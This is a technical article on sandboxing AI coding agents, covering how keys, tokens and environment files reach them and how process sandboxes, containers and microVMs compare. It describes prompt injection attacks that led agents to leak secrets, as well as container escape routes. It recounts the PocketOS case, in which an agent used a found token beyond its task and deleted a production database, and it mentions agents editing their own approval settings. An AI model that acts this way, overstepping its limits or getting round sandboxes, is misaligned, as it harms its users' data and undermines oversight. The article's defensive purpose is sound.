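# Sandboxing AI coding agents: containers, file access and secrets

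## Why a coding agent can reach everything its user can

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the code editor Cursor, is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until it has completed a software task. Developers typically start one in the project directory, or workspace, on the same computer that holds their private files, server login keys and cloud credentials. Without a sandbox, the agent can reach everything the developer can, because common operating systems give a program the rights of the person who started it, whatever the program is for. Sandboxing enforces limits on what the agent's commands can read, change or connect to, using the operating system's own access rules, a container or a virtual machine.

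### From the model's text to a running process

A coding agent's model cannot run anything itself. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the model returns structured text that names a command, according to Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation. The application around the model runs that command in a shell (the program that interprets command lines) and sends the output back as text. The model then asks for another command or gives its answer. Each command therefore runs with the rights of that application, which is an ordinary program on the developer's machine.

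In Anthropic's sample code, the application starts the shell as a child process with the same account and environment as its own. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, according to Anthropic's tools reference, with the aliases, functions and options from the developer's shell startup file already loaded. Either way, the command runs under the developer's account.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls what the user's account can reach, because it carries out every program's requests for files, network and memory. On Linux each process has a number that identifies a user and others that identify the user's groups. Each file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions for reading, writing and executing. When a process asks for a file, the kernel compares the process's numbers with the file's permissions, regardless of the purpose of the request. A new process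 gets copies of its parent's numbers, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, and it normally keeps them when it loads a different program. (A few specially marked programs, such as `sudo`, switch to another account.) The shell therefore inherits the agent's numbers, the test runner inherits the shell's, and any script that the tests start inherits the test runner's. All of them can read a private key that only the user may read, because that permission blocks other accounts but not the user's own programs.

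A child process also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, as the Linux manual's *environ(7)* describes. These are named text values that a program receives when it starts. Developers often keep API keys (strings that give access to an online service) in them because software can read a key there with no further setup. Codex used to pass its whole environment to every command the agent ran. Its developers acknowledged, in the note to *feat: introduce support for shell_environment_policy*, that those commands could therefore read the OpenAI key that Codex needed for its own calls to the model. They thought this a poor default and added a setting to control which variables a command receives.

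A coding agent can also use the developer's open logins. When a developer logs in to a cloud provider from the command line, the login tool leaves a token in the home directory, or a helper program holds the token and answers requests from the developer's user account, so the developer does not have to type the password for each command. Any process running under that account can use the login. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that Claude can do whatever the user can do from the command line. Claude Code checks many actions before they run, either by asking the user or, in the default mode of recent versions, by using a classifier to block risky ones. These checks do not reduce the rights of a command once it has started.

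### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Giving a coding agent all of its user's access breaks the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an error, and it also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Under this principle, a test runner could reach the project and its libraries but not the developer's server keys.

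The test runner instead has ambient authority, meaning rights it can use because of whose account it runs under, without anyone having granted them for the task. The opposite is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. A 2017 post on the blog Habitat Chronicles tentatively traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Input redirection in Unix is close to a capability. If a developer types `sort names.txt`, the sorting program receives a name and opens the file with the developer's full authority, which would also let it open any of the developer's other files. If the developer types `sort < names.txt`, the shell opens the file and passes the open file to the program. The program then needs no right to open anything, although on an ordinary system it still has one.

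*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why it matters that a program can get a file's name from one source and the right to write to it from another. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code) in a system directory. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a license to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's license and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

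Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse names in the system directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to send output there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list would need updating whenever someone added one. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or its user's, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. The code had been correct until the staff granted the license. In Hardy's account, the compiler was a deputy serving two masters, with no way to keep their authority separate. His solution was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have the user supply one for the debugging output. A user who could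 not write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply.

An agent might be asked to fix a bug that a stranger has reported on a public issue tracker. In the report, the stranger asks for the contents of a settings file in the developer's home directory, supposedly to help reproduce the bug. The agent treats this as part of the job, opens the file and quotes it in its public reply. The stranger could not have read the file and supplied only its name. The agent had the right to open it through the developer's account, so the kernel's check passed, as the check at Tymshare had.

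The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler because an agent takes names from everything it reads, including error messages, source code comments and documentation. The compiler took the file name through a single, known input, which a designer could replace with a capability. The remedy for an agent therefore has to be coarser. The agent gets access to the workspace and nothing else, so a name that points outside the workspace opens nothing. This would probably not have satisfied Hardy, who held that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that systems which added them to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. A sandbox on a developer's laptop only reduces ambient authority. Whatever authority it leaves inside is still ambient, so the agent can still misuse it on a stranger's behalf.

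### Mistakes, injected instructions and overreach

A coding agent can do damage without an attacker. It can get a path wrong and delete a directory, or mistake the live database for the test copy and change it. A sandbox against mistakes has to keep the damage small and reversible, and fairly crude limits are enough because nobody is looking for gaps in them. The agent's permission to change things matters most, since reading the wrong file by mistake is usually harmless. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the model edits it so the developer can restore it, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints can't undo actions on remote databases, APIs or deployments.

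In a prompt injection, an agent follows text in something it reads as if it were an instruction from its user, as with the bug report above. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on AI agents, several of them on coding tools. In one, a ticket in the project tracker Jira led Cursor to leak secrets from the repository and cloud credentials from the developer's own files. This attack worked only if the developer had switched off confirmation prompts. In another, hidden text in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys and send them out through a network command that it could run without approval. Both attacks required the agent to be able to read secrets and send them out, so a sandbox against prompt injection has to limit reading and outgoing connections as well as writing.

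Whatever limits the agent's access also has to withstand an attacker, so it can't rely on the model's own judgment. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will find the other 1%. Training a model to ignore instructions in data helps, but agents are useful partly because they take guidance from what they read. A tool's documentation, for example, has to influence how the agent uses the tool. Even a model that obeyed no injected commands could pass a tool a bad argument taken from a misleading example, since anything it does with data will reflect the data.

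This has led to interest in enforcing limits outside the model. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code's permission rules check the text of a command before it runs, whereas the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, whatever the model chose to run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, which treats the model as an untrusted user and the program around it as the kernel. In all four general-purpose assistants the paper examined, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. The paper left out coding agents on the grounds that they run in more tightly controlled environments. That may be true of hosted agents, but it hardly describes one running in a developer's own terminal.

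Overreach is harder to classify. It happens when an agent working on its user's task meets an obstacle and gets round it with rights the user never meant it to use for that purpose. The agent that deleted production data at the software company PocketOS is an example. A filter for malicious text would not catch this, because there is no attacker and the agent's command may be exactly the one it intended. Christodorescu and colleagues note in one line that agents may evade a security policy because they tend toward reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success by unintended means.

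A sandbox against overreach must leave no spare credentials within reach that would solve the agent's problem, and it must keep its own controls where the agent cannot change them, because the agent treats a refusal as another obstacle. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. By default that retry needs the user's approval, and a setting can forbid it. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands that ran without approval. The attack on Amp used prompt injection, but an agent trying to get around its limits could have changed the same file. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing such files.

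### The difficulty of stating an agent's needs in advance

If the harms come from surplus rights, an agent should get only the rights it needs, but someone has to work out what those are. For an ordinary program, this is possible. The developer of an Android app chooses from a fixed set of permissions, the app does a fixed set of things, and a reviewer can read its code to check whether it needs the permissions it requests. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has no fixed program to review, because the model in effect writes a new one for each task. They also argue that no developer writes the policy for an agent, which leaves only a user who describes the task in a sentence of plain language and may have no security training.

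One example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for hosting code, that the work is done. Least privilege here means the agent can open that issue and write in its comment box, but can't access anything else in the user's GitLab account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out a policy from the new request, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. Or it could adjust the policy as it goes, but then it would be deciding on permissions while the agent's context contains text from strangers.

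The access an agent needs for a bug fix is even harder to specify in advance. Anthropic describes how Claude might handle a request to fix failing tests by running them, reading the errors, searching for the relevant source files, reading and editing those files, and running the tests again. Nobody knows which files it will have to change until it has searched. Anthropic tells users that they don't need to specify files or commands. Not having to do so is much of the reason to use an agent.

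Rules about individual tool calls can reduce attacks on an agent that acts only through narrow tools. Christodorescu and colleagues cite Progent, a language for writing such rules, which cut the rate of successful attacks in one benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2% while the agents stayed about as useful. But these rules need tools with a definite meaning, such as "send this message to this person", and a coding agent's main tool is a shell, which can do nearly anything. Anthropic's sample code includes a list of permitted commands, but Anthropic calls the check a tripwire for obvious mistakes and names isolation as the real control.

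Even a perfect access list can't control where data goes after an agent reads it. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a coding agent that needs an API key to upload a container image. An access rule can only allow or deny access to the key, and it has to allow it for the upload to work. Under least privilege, the key should also go only to the upload service. Information-flow control, a technique from security research, enforces this kind of limit by attaching labels to data and tracking them through a program. It fails at the model because any part of the output may reflect any part of the input. Every output therefore has to carry all the input's labels, and the labels soon stop distinguishing one piece of data from another.

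A developer can realistically write an upper limit on the agent's access, covering what nearly any task in the project would need. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that start from no access and add permissions, because a permission left out by mistake causes a visible failure, while a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years. Those failures can still disrupt work. The blog post *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) reports a colleague's suggestion to use file permissions to keep the agent away from the file that holds a project's secrets. The author objected that the application might need that file when it runs in test mode, and that a separate account for the agent would severely restrict what it could do.

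A typical bug fix involves reading the source code, changing some of it, running the tests and perhaps downloading a library. An agent running under the developer's account can also reach the rest of the home directory, every stored login, every environment variable and any address on the internet. Sandboxing the agent means deciding which of these rights can be removed while still letting it do its work.

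## How keys, tokens and environment files reach the agent

Anyone who copies a secret from a developer's laptop can, in most cases, use it from any machine for anything it permits. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the secrets that coding agents commonly inherit: an SSH key for encrypted login to remote servers, an access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud profile and a token for publishing packages.

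An agent can have access to a secret itself or only be able to use it through another program. If it has read a token, it can copy the token into a file, a commit or a web request, and whoever finds that copy can use it until someone revokes the token. If it can only ask another program to use the token, its access lasts as long as that program accepts its requests. The agent may do just as much harm in that time. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorized but destructive operation.

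### Files in the home directory and the project

SSH keys sit in `~/.ssh`, Amazon's cloud tool writes its keys to `~/.aws/credentials`, and the package manager npm can read a publishing token from `~/.npmrc`. When the agent reads one of these files, its contents, including the secret, go to the model as command output. This leaves a copy in the session's transcript and, with a hosted model, another on the provider's servers.

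Malware has already used coding agents to look for such files. In 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. According to Ganesan, the malware also started AI command-line tools it found on those machines and had them search for secrets.

Secrets tend to exist in several places at once. For its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised by the Shai-Hulud 2 worm. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places each. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the figures may not describe a typical laptop. Still, a developer who protects only one file has probably missed some copies.

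An environment file, usually called `.env`, is a text file in the project directory that holds settings, such as a database password, that the application loads when it starts. A sandbox that confines the agent to the workspace leaves this file readable because it is inside the workspace. Searching the project for the name of a setting can return the line with its value, even if the agent is not looking for the file. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the file a convenience and not a security boundary, and suggests giving the agent an example file with the names but not the values. A line in the project's instructions telling Claude not to read secrets is only a preference. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so its file rules protect only what the developer names.

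### Environment variables and connected tools

An agent can read secrets in environment variables without opening a file, because any command that lists the environment shows their values. A crash report that includes the values also exposes them. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack on coding agents running on build servers, in which the attackers put instructions into the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agents followed the instructions and leaked the repository's secrets from their environment through the code host. Developers often set such variables in a shell startup file, so the agent may still be able to read a secret there after it has been removed from the agent's environment.

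Many agents also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a separate program, the MCP server, takes the agent's requests and calls the service. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% of which required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant an application limited access. GitGuardian notes that popular setup guides often recommend pasting the key into a configuration file. It found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid.

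Normally, the MCP server adds the token to each request, so the agent can use the token without seeing it. But if the configuration file is on the same laptop, the agent's shell can read the token there. Attackers can also exploit the agent's access without exposing the token. In a 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub through MCP, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The token covered every repository the user could reach.

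The agent's own configuration file can hold more secrets than any other file. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a researcher, O'Reilly, who found hundreds of agent servers exposed to the internet. Anyone who got into one could read months of private messages and a configuration file with every credential the agent used. These agents handled their owners' conversations, but coding agents also tend to keep their settings and transcripts in one directory.

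### The SSH agent

The SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small background program that keeps a developer's unlocked private key in memory. When the developer logs in to a server with that key, the server requires a signature that only the key can produce. Programs use an environment variable to find the SSH agent and can request signatures from it, but they can't request the key itself.

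A coding agent that inherits the `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` variable can use the developer's SSH agent to log in to any server that accepts the developer's key, or to push code to GitHub, without having the key. This works even if a passphrase encrypts the key file on disk. The key does not appear in the transcript, and the coding agent can get no more signatures once the developer removes the key from the SSH agent.

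While a program can reach the SSH agent, it has all the access the key grants. By default the agent signs for any program running under the account without asking. The developer can make it ask for confirmation each time, but the prompt gives little information about what the signature is for, and people soon approve it without checking. A single login can also lead to lasting access, because a program logged in to a server can often change which keys the server accepts. Ganesan proposes a stricter signer that would serve only processes it had launched and would ask a person to approve risky actions. The design has not been fully implemented, and Ganesan concedes that the process check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably establish which program started which.

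Git's credential helpers store tokens for connections over the web. A helper returns the token itself to the program that asks, because Git has to send it to the server, so an agent that queries a helper gets the token.

### What tools print into the conversation

With a coding agent, a token printed by debugging code stays in the transcript, and the model can repeat it. Printing a token was a minor lapse when only the developer saw the screen.

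*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are folders of instructions for the model, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task such as sending mail. The researchers drew a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a snapshot of the marketplace SkillsMP taken on 12 February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credentials, then kept as candidates the 3,156 skills whose instructions described handling a credential or whose code passed one to a function that prints, saves or sends data.

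The researchers ran each candidate skill in a container with Claude Code at its default settings and planted fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and program arguments. Each fake credential contained a marker so that they could trace any leak to the skill responsible. They ran every skill three times on ordinary work and three times on material that contained an injected instruction. Three of them then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and judged 907 harmless, mostly because the skill had declared that it would send the credential and needed to do so.

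The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues between them. Chen and colleagues attributed the issues to carelessness in 437 of these skills and to malice in 83. Some skills leaked in more than one way, so the rows for careless leaks below add up to more than 437.

| How the secret leaked | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: printed or logged | 1,007 | 352 |
| Carelessness: written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
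| Carelessness: passed in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Carelessness: left in shell history, temporary files or caches | 5 | 5 |
| Malice: back doors, disguised code, theft of keys and similar | 337 | 83 |

Printing accounts for 73.5% of the careless issues and about 59% of all issues. One skill for Google's office software printed both the token that gives access to the account and the token that renews that access. However, many leaks needed an attacker's help. In 237 of the careless skills, the credential appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, but it also appeared when the material contained an injected instruction.

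The count probably misses some leaks, because the code analysis did not follow a secret from one variable to another and each run stopped after two minutes. The severity is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable, but if a token has only reached the conversation, an attacker still needs a prompt injection, access to the transcript or some other way to get it out.

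### Copies in logs and commits

According to Kenney and colleagues, a secret that appears once in a conversation can spread to the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and any code the model writes. Claude Code, for example, saves its sessions as plain text in the home directory, where a later session can read them. Deleting the original file does not remove these copies.

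Copied secrets are easiest to count in commits. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits made in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer secrets per commit. The leak rate was 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code and 1.5% for all public commits, as SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) also reported.

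The comparison is crude. The 1.5% matches the year's secrets divided by the year's 1.94 billion commits, so it appears to measure secrets per commit, not the share of commits that contain a secret. If Claude Code's commits are larger than average, or come more often from new projects that connect to several services, its rate would be higher even if the model were no more careless than a person. GitGuardian cautions against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to accept and push.

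The skills study has a similar gap. About 72% of the skills with credentials written into them had commit messages that mentioned an AI assistant, but the study does not give the share among skills that did not leak, so the figure is weak evidence of a link between AI assistants and leaks.

Removing a secret from the code rarely helps once it is public. Chen and colleagues found credentials that developers had deleted still present in more than 50 forks (independent copies of a repository). Only revoking the secret makes the copies useless, and often nobody revokes it. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

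### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database.

The only account we have of what the agent was doing at the time is a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane wrote that Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and wrote that he had no idea it could also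 delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, had not checked, and had broken its rules against destructive commands. Crane presents this as a confession. The explanation may well be right, but the model generated it afterward from the same conversation, so it may not match what caused the deletion.

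Railway confirmed on its blog that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately with no way to undo it (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab also repeats the claim that the agent found the token on the user's machine, though Railway could hardly have verified that from its own records. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

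The loss was temporary, though many retellings leave out the recovery. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he had been able to restore was three months old. He had spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, and both Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware describe the recovery as complete.

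Several things had to go wrong at once, and a sandbox addresses only some of them. The agent could read a token it did not need. Confining the agent to its workspace would have hidden the token only if the file was outside the workspace, and Crane does not say where the file was. Blocking connections to Railway would have stopped the request wherever the token was.

The token also allowed far too much. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, which Abdelwahab contradicts. Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could cover just one environment. Abdelwahab admits that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. A token for staging alone would presumably have failed on a production volume. But if Crane needed to manage domains in production, a narrower token might not have helped, because the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict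 where a token works, not which operations it allows.

Railway users had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in the dashboard, but could not reverse one made through the API. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call while trying to repair a database that would not start, according to the support thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The backups did not protect Crane either, because deleting the volume also removed them from his view. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, according to Abdelwahab, and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups.

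### Seven secrets on one laptop

Suppose a developer maintains a booking website and a small open-source library, and starts a coding agent in the website's project directory without a sandbox. The agent can reach seven secrets. The third column of the table gives the harm if someone else gets a copy, and the fourth gives the harm if the agent uses the secret where it is.

| Secret | Route to the agent | If someone else gets a copy | If the agent uses it |
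|---|---|---|---|
| Server key | SSH key file in the home directory, encrypted with a passphrase; the SSH agent holds it unlocked | Little, unless they also get the passphrase | It can log in to the live web server and change or delete anything the developer can |
| GitHub token | Settings file of GitHub's command-line tool | They can copy private code and push changes from anywhere | It can push to the wrong branch or post private code in public |
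| Cloud key | `~/.aws/credentials` | They can copy stored files and run servers at the company's expense | It can delete servers and storage |
| npm token | `~/.npmrc` | They can publish a malicious version of the library to everyone who installs it | It can publish an unfinished release |
| Database password | `.env` in the project; also error messages from failed tests | They can copy customers' records if they can reach the database | It can change or delete those records |
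| Model API key | Environment variable, set in the shell startup file | They can run up the developer's bill | Its scripts can run up the same bill |
| Tracker token | Configuration file of the issue tracker's MCP server | They can read private tickets and post as the developer | It can copy a private ticket into a public one |

The harms depend on details the developer may have forgotten. For instance, the password in `.env` might open the live database because the developer once needed real data to investigate a customer's complaint and never switched back. The cloud key might belong to an administrator because that was the quickest way to get the first deployment working.

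When the developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, running the test may require a database password, though one for a test database would be enough. The agent needs the GitHub token only if it will push the fix itself. The agent program may need the model API key to call the model, but the commands it runs do not. The tracker token helps if the bug report is in the tracker. The task does not require the server key, the cloud key or the npm token.

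## Choosing between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine

The developer with seven secrets on one laptop wants the agent to run the website's tests without being able to reach the server key, the cloud key or the npm token. A process sandbox runs the agent's commands directly on the developer's system but restricts what the kernel lets them do. A container gives the commands their own files, processes and network, but they still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine gives them their own kernel too. Each step isolates the agent further from the host, but usually adds something to install, start and keep up to date.

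### Process sandboxes

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. A process sandbox adds rules that the kernel checks when it receives these calls, on top of ordinary file permissions. Every program that a confined command starts inherits the rules, so a test runner can't bypass them by launching a script.

On macOS, both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt, which comes with the operating system. The agent program supplies a profile that allows or denies kinds of access, and the system applies it to the command as it starts. The kernel checks each operation as it happens, so a rule against writing to certain files also covers files created later in the session.

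Linux has several smaller sandboxing mechanisms, which agents combine. Bubblewrap builds a private view of the system out of namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of a normally shared resource, such as the file tree or the network. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Codex uses Bubblewrap. Codex makes the whole disk read-only for each command, restores write access to chosen directories, and runs the command in a network namespace with no outside connection. The command can still read the developer's keys unless further file rules hide them. Bubblewrap also fixes its view at launch. Anthropic warns that, on Linux, its own sandbox's built-in protection for sensitive project files does not cover copies that a session creates later.

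Landlock lets a program give up rights without an administrator's help. The program lists the directories it needs, the kernel refuses access to the rest, and neither the program nor anything it starts can get the rights back. Later versions of Landlock added rules for TCP ports (the numbered endpoints of network connections) and for signals between processes. Seccomp filters system calls. It can refuse a call, but it can't judge one by the file name or network address involved, because the filter receives only the memory location of that data.

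*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox that works around this limit. Landlock and seccomp enforce every rule that the developer can fix in advance. When a rule depends on the destination of a connection, seccomp pauses the call and hands it to a supervisor program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it approved the original call instead, another thread in the confined program could change the address between the check and the connection. Sandlock refuses to run on Linux versions older than 6.12, where it could apply only weaker rules.

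A command can escape a process sandbox if the kernel has an exploitable flaw, if a rule allows too much, or if a program outside the sandbox acts on the command's behalf. The sandbox may also cover less than its user assumes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, while the file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) run directly on the host. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime package puts the whole program behind the same boundary, but Anthropic still labels it a beta research preview.

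The Linux version uses bubblewrap, which needs the kernel to let ordinary users create namespaces. Some distributions restrict this because it exposes more of the kernel to every program. For Ubuntu 24.04, OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends loading a security profile that exempts bubblewrap. If that fails, OpenAI suggests turning the restriction off for the whole machine, which lets the agent's sandbox work but also gives every other program the extra access.

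### Containers

Containers use many of the same kernel features as process sandboxes, but a container starts without access to the host's files. Docker, the best-known container tool, creates a container from an image, a packaged set of files holding a small Linux system and the tools a project needs. Namespaces give the container its own process list, network and file tree. Files on the host's disk appear in that tree only if someone mounts a host directory, which makes it visible at a path inside the container.

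Control groups cap the container's memory, processor time and number of processes. Linux also divides the root account's power into privileges called capabilities, such as the right to load kernel modules or reconfigure the network, and a container normally runs with only some of them. These capabilities are attached to a process and have little to do with the unforgeable tickets that Hardy wanted.

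A process sandbox starts with the developer's whole laptop and restricts what the agent can access. A container starts from an image, and the developer adds only the workspace, so the SSH keys are absent. The agent can also install system packages in a container without changing the host. Doing this in a process sandbox is awkward because package managers write to many parts of the disk.

A command can escape a container through a flaw in the kernel, a flaw in the runtime (the program that sets up the container), or a setting that gives the command access to the host.

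### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor, which Google develops, adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes a much narrower set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker who has an exploit for the host's kernel therefore has to get through gVisor's kernel first. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under it, and Wang and Zheng note that some build tools depend on kernel behavior that gVisor does not reproduce exactly.

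A virtual machine boots a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware, and programs inside make their system calls to that kernel. A hypervisor on the host uses support in the processor to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and needs another flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual devices to reach the host. MicroVMs are virtual machines with few virtual devices, and they start quickly. Firecracker is the best-known program for running them, and Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

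Even the strongest of these boundaries has deliberate openings. Anthropic points out that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that any sandbox with a writable project directory lets the agent change the code in it. No sandbox changes what the agent sends to the model's provider.

### Whether a container is enough

Processes in an ordinary container send their system calls to the host's kernel, so one exploitable flaw there is enough for an escape, as Podala Narasimha argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026). AWS wrote in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and does not use them to isolate its customers from each other. Process sandboxes have the same weakness. Wang and Zheng put kernel flaws outside Sandlock's scope and recommend a microVM for hostile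 code from many customers.

How much this matters to a developer depends on who is likely to attack. A kernel exploit is hard to find and has to work on the developer's particular kernel. None of the attacks on coding agents described so far needed one, because the agent already had access to the secrets. With a container, harm is more likely to come from a setting that gives the agent that access again.

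The simplest such setting is a mounted home directory. Developers mount it to give the agent their Git settings and logins, but the container then holds the SSH key, the cloud key, the npm token and nearly everything else on the list of seven. The agent can read all of it even if the kernel is secure.

Mounting the Docker socket is worse, because it in effect gives the agent root on the host. The socket is the file through which programs send requests to Docker's background service, which normally runs as root and will start a new container with whatever host access the request specifies. Privileged mode has a similar result, because it restores the capabilities that Docker had removed and exposes the host's devices. Podala Narasimha calls privileged mode, shared host namespaces and mounted host directories the most direct paths from a compromised container to the host.

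Developers choose these settings partly out of need. Many projects start a database or other services in containers as part of their tests, so the agent needs a Docker service to talk to. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) acknowledges that running Docker inside an ordinary container requires elevated privileges, which undermine the isolation. The usual alternative is to give the container access to the host's Docker socket. A microVM with its own Docker service needs neither elevated privileges nor the host's socket, which is probably the best reason to use one if kernel exploits aren't a concern.

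The runtime can fail as well. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced fixes on 5 November 2025 for three high-severity flaws in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to start containers. All three allowed a full escape to the host. The fixes are in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The attacks depended on starting a container with a specially prepared configuration, which could come from an untrusted image or a Dockerfile (the recipe from which Docker builds an image). A coding agent that clones a stranger's repository and builds its Dockerfile could therefore trigger an attack even if nobody chose to run an untrusted image.

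Some containers were safer than others even before the fixes. For two of the flaws, Sarai suggests running the container's programs as a non-root user or using a user namespace, which makes the container's root an unprivileged account on the host. For the third flaw, the suggested mitigation is a rootless container, in which the runtime itself runs without root. The third flaw could bypass AppArmor and SELinux, which add access rules to the Linux kernel, so they were not a dependable defense. The maintainers of two other runtimes, crun and youki, were working on similar flaws at the same time.

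Container runtimes still need patching. In June 2026, AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) covered five more flaws, this time in the part of the container runtime containerd that serves Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers.

A container is enough for a developer whose agent works on familiar code, provided that the container runs without root, mounts only the workspace and has a patched runtime. The main danger in that case is a mistake or an injected instruction, and neither is likely to involve a kernel exploit. A container isn't enough when someone hostile chooses the code that runs and the host holds something worth the effort of escaping. On a Mac or Windows laptop, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that escapes its container reaches the virtual machine and not the laptop directly, although it can probably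 use any folders the laptop shares with the virtual machine.

### A hardened sandbox, setting by setting

Podala Narasimha gives a complete configuration for a sandbox where an agent runs code it has generated. The configuration is for Kubernetes, which starts containers in small groups called pods, but most of the settings have equivalents in Docker.

| Setting | What it does | What it guards against |
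|---|---|---|
| Runtime class `gvisor` | Runs the pod on gVisor's kernel; on Microsoft's cloud, the equivalent setting starts a Kata virtual machine | An exploit for the server's kernel |
| No automatic service account token | Leaves out the login token that Kubernetes normally puts in every pod | Commands that use the token to control the cluster |
| Non-root user | Makes Kubernetes refuse to start the container as root | Attacks that need root inside the container, as two of the runc attacks did |
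| Default seccomp profile | Refuses system calls that ordinary programs rarely need | Attacks on little-used parts of the kernel |
| No privilege escalation | Stops programs such as `sudo` from raising a process's rights | A return to root after the container has started |
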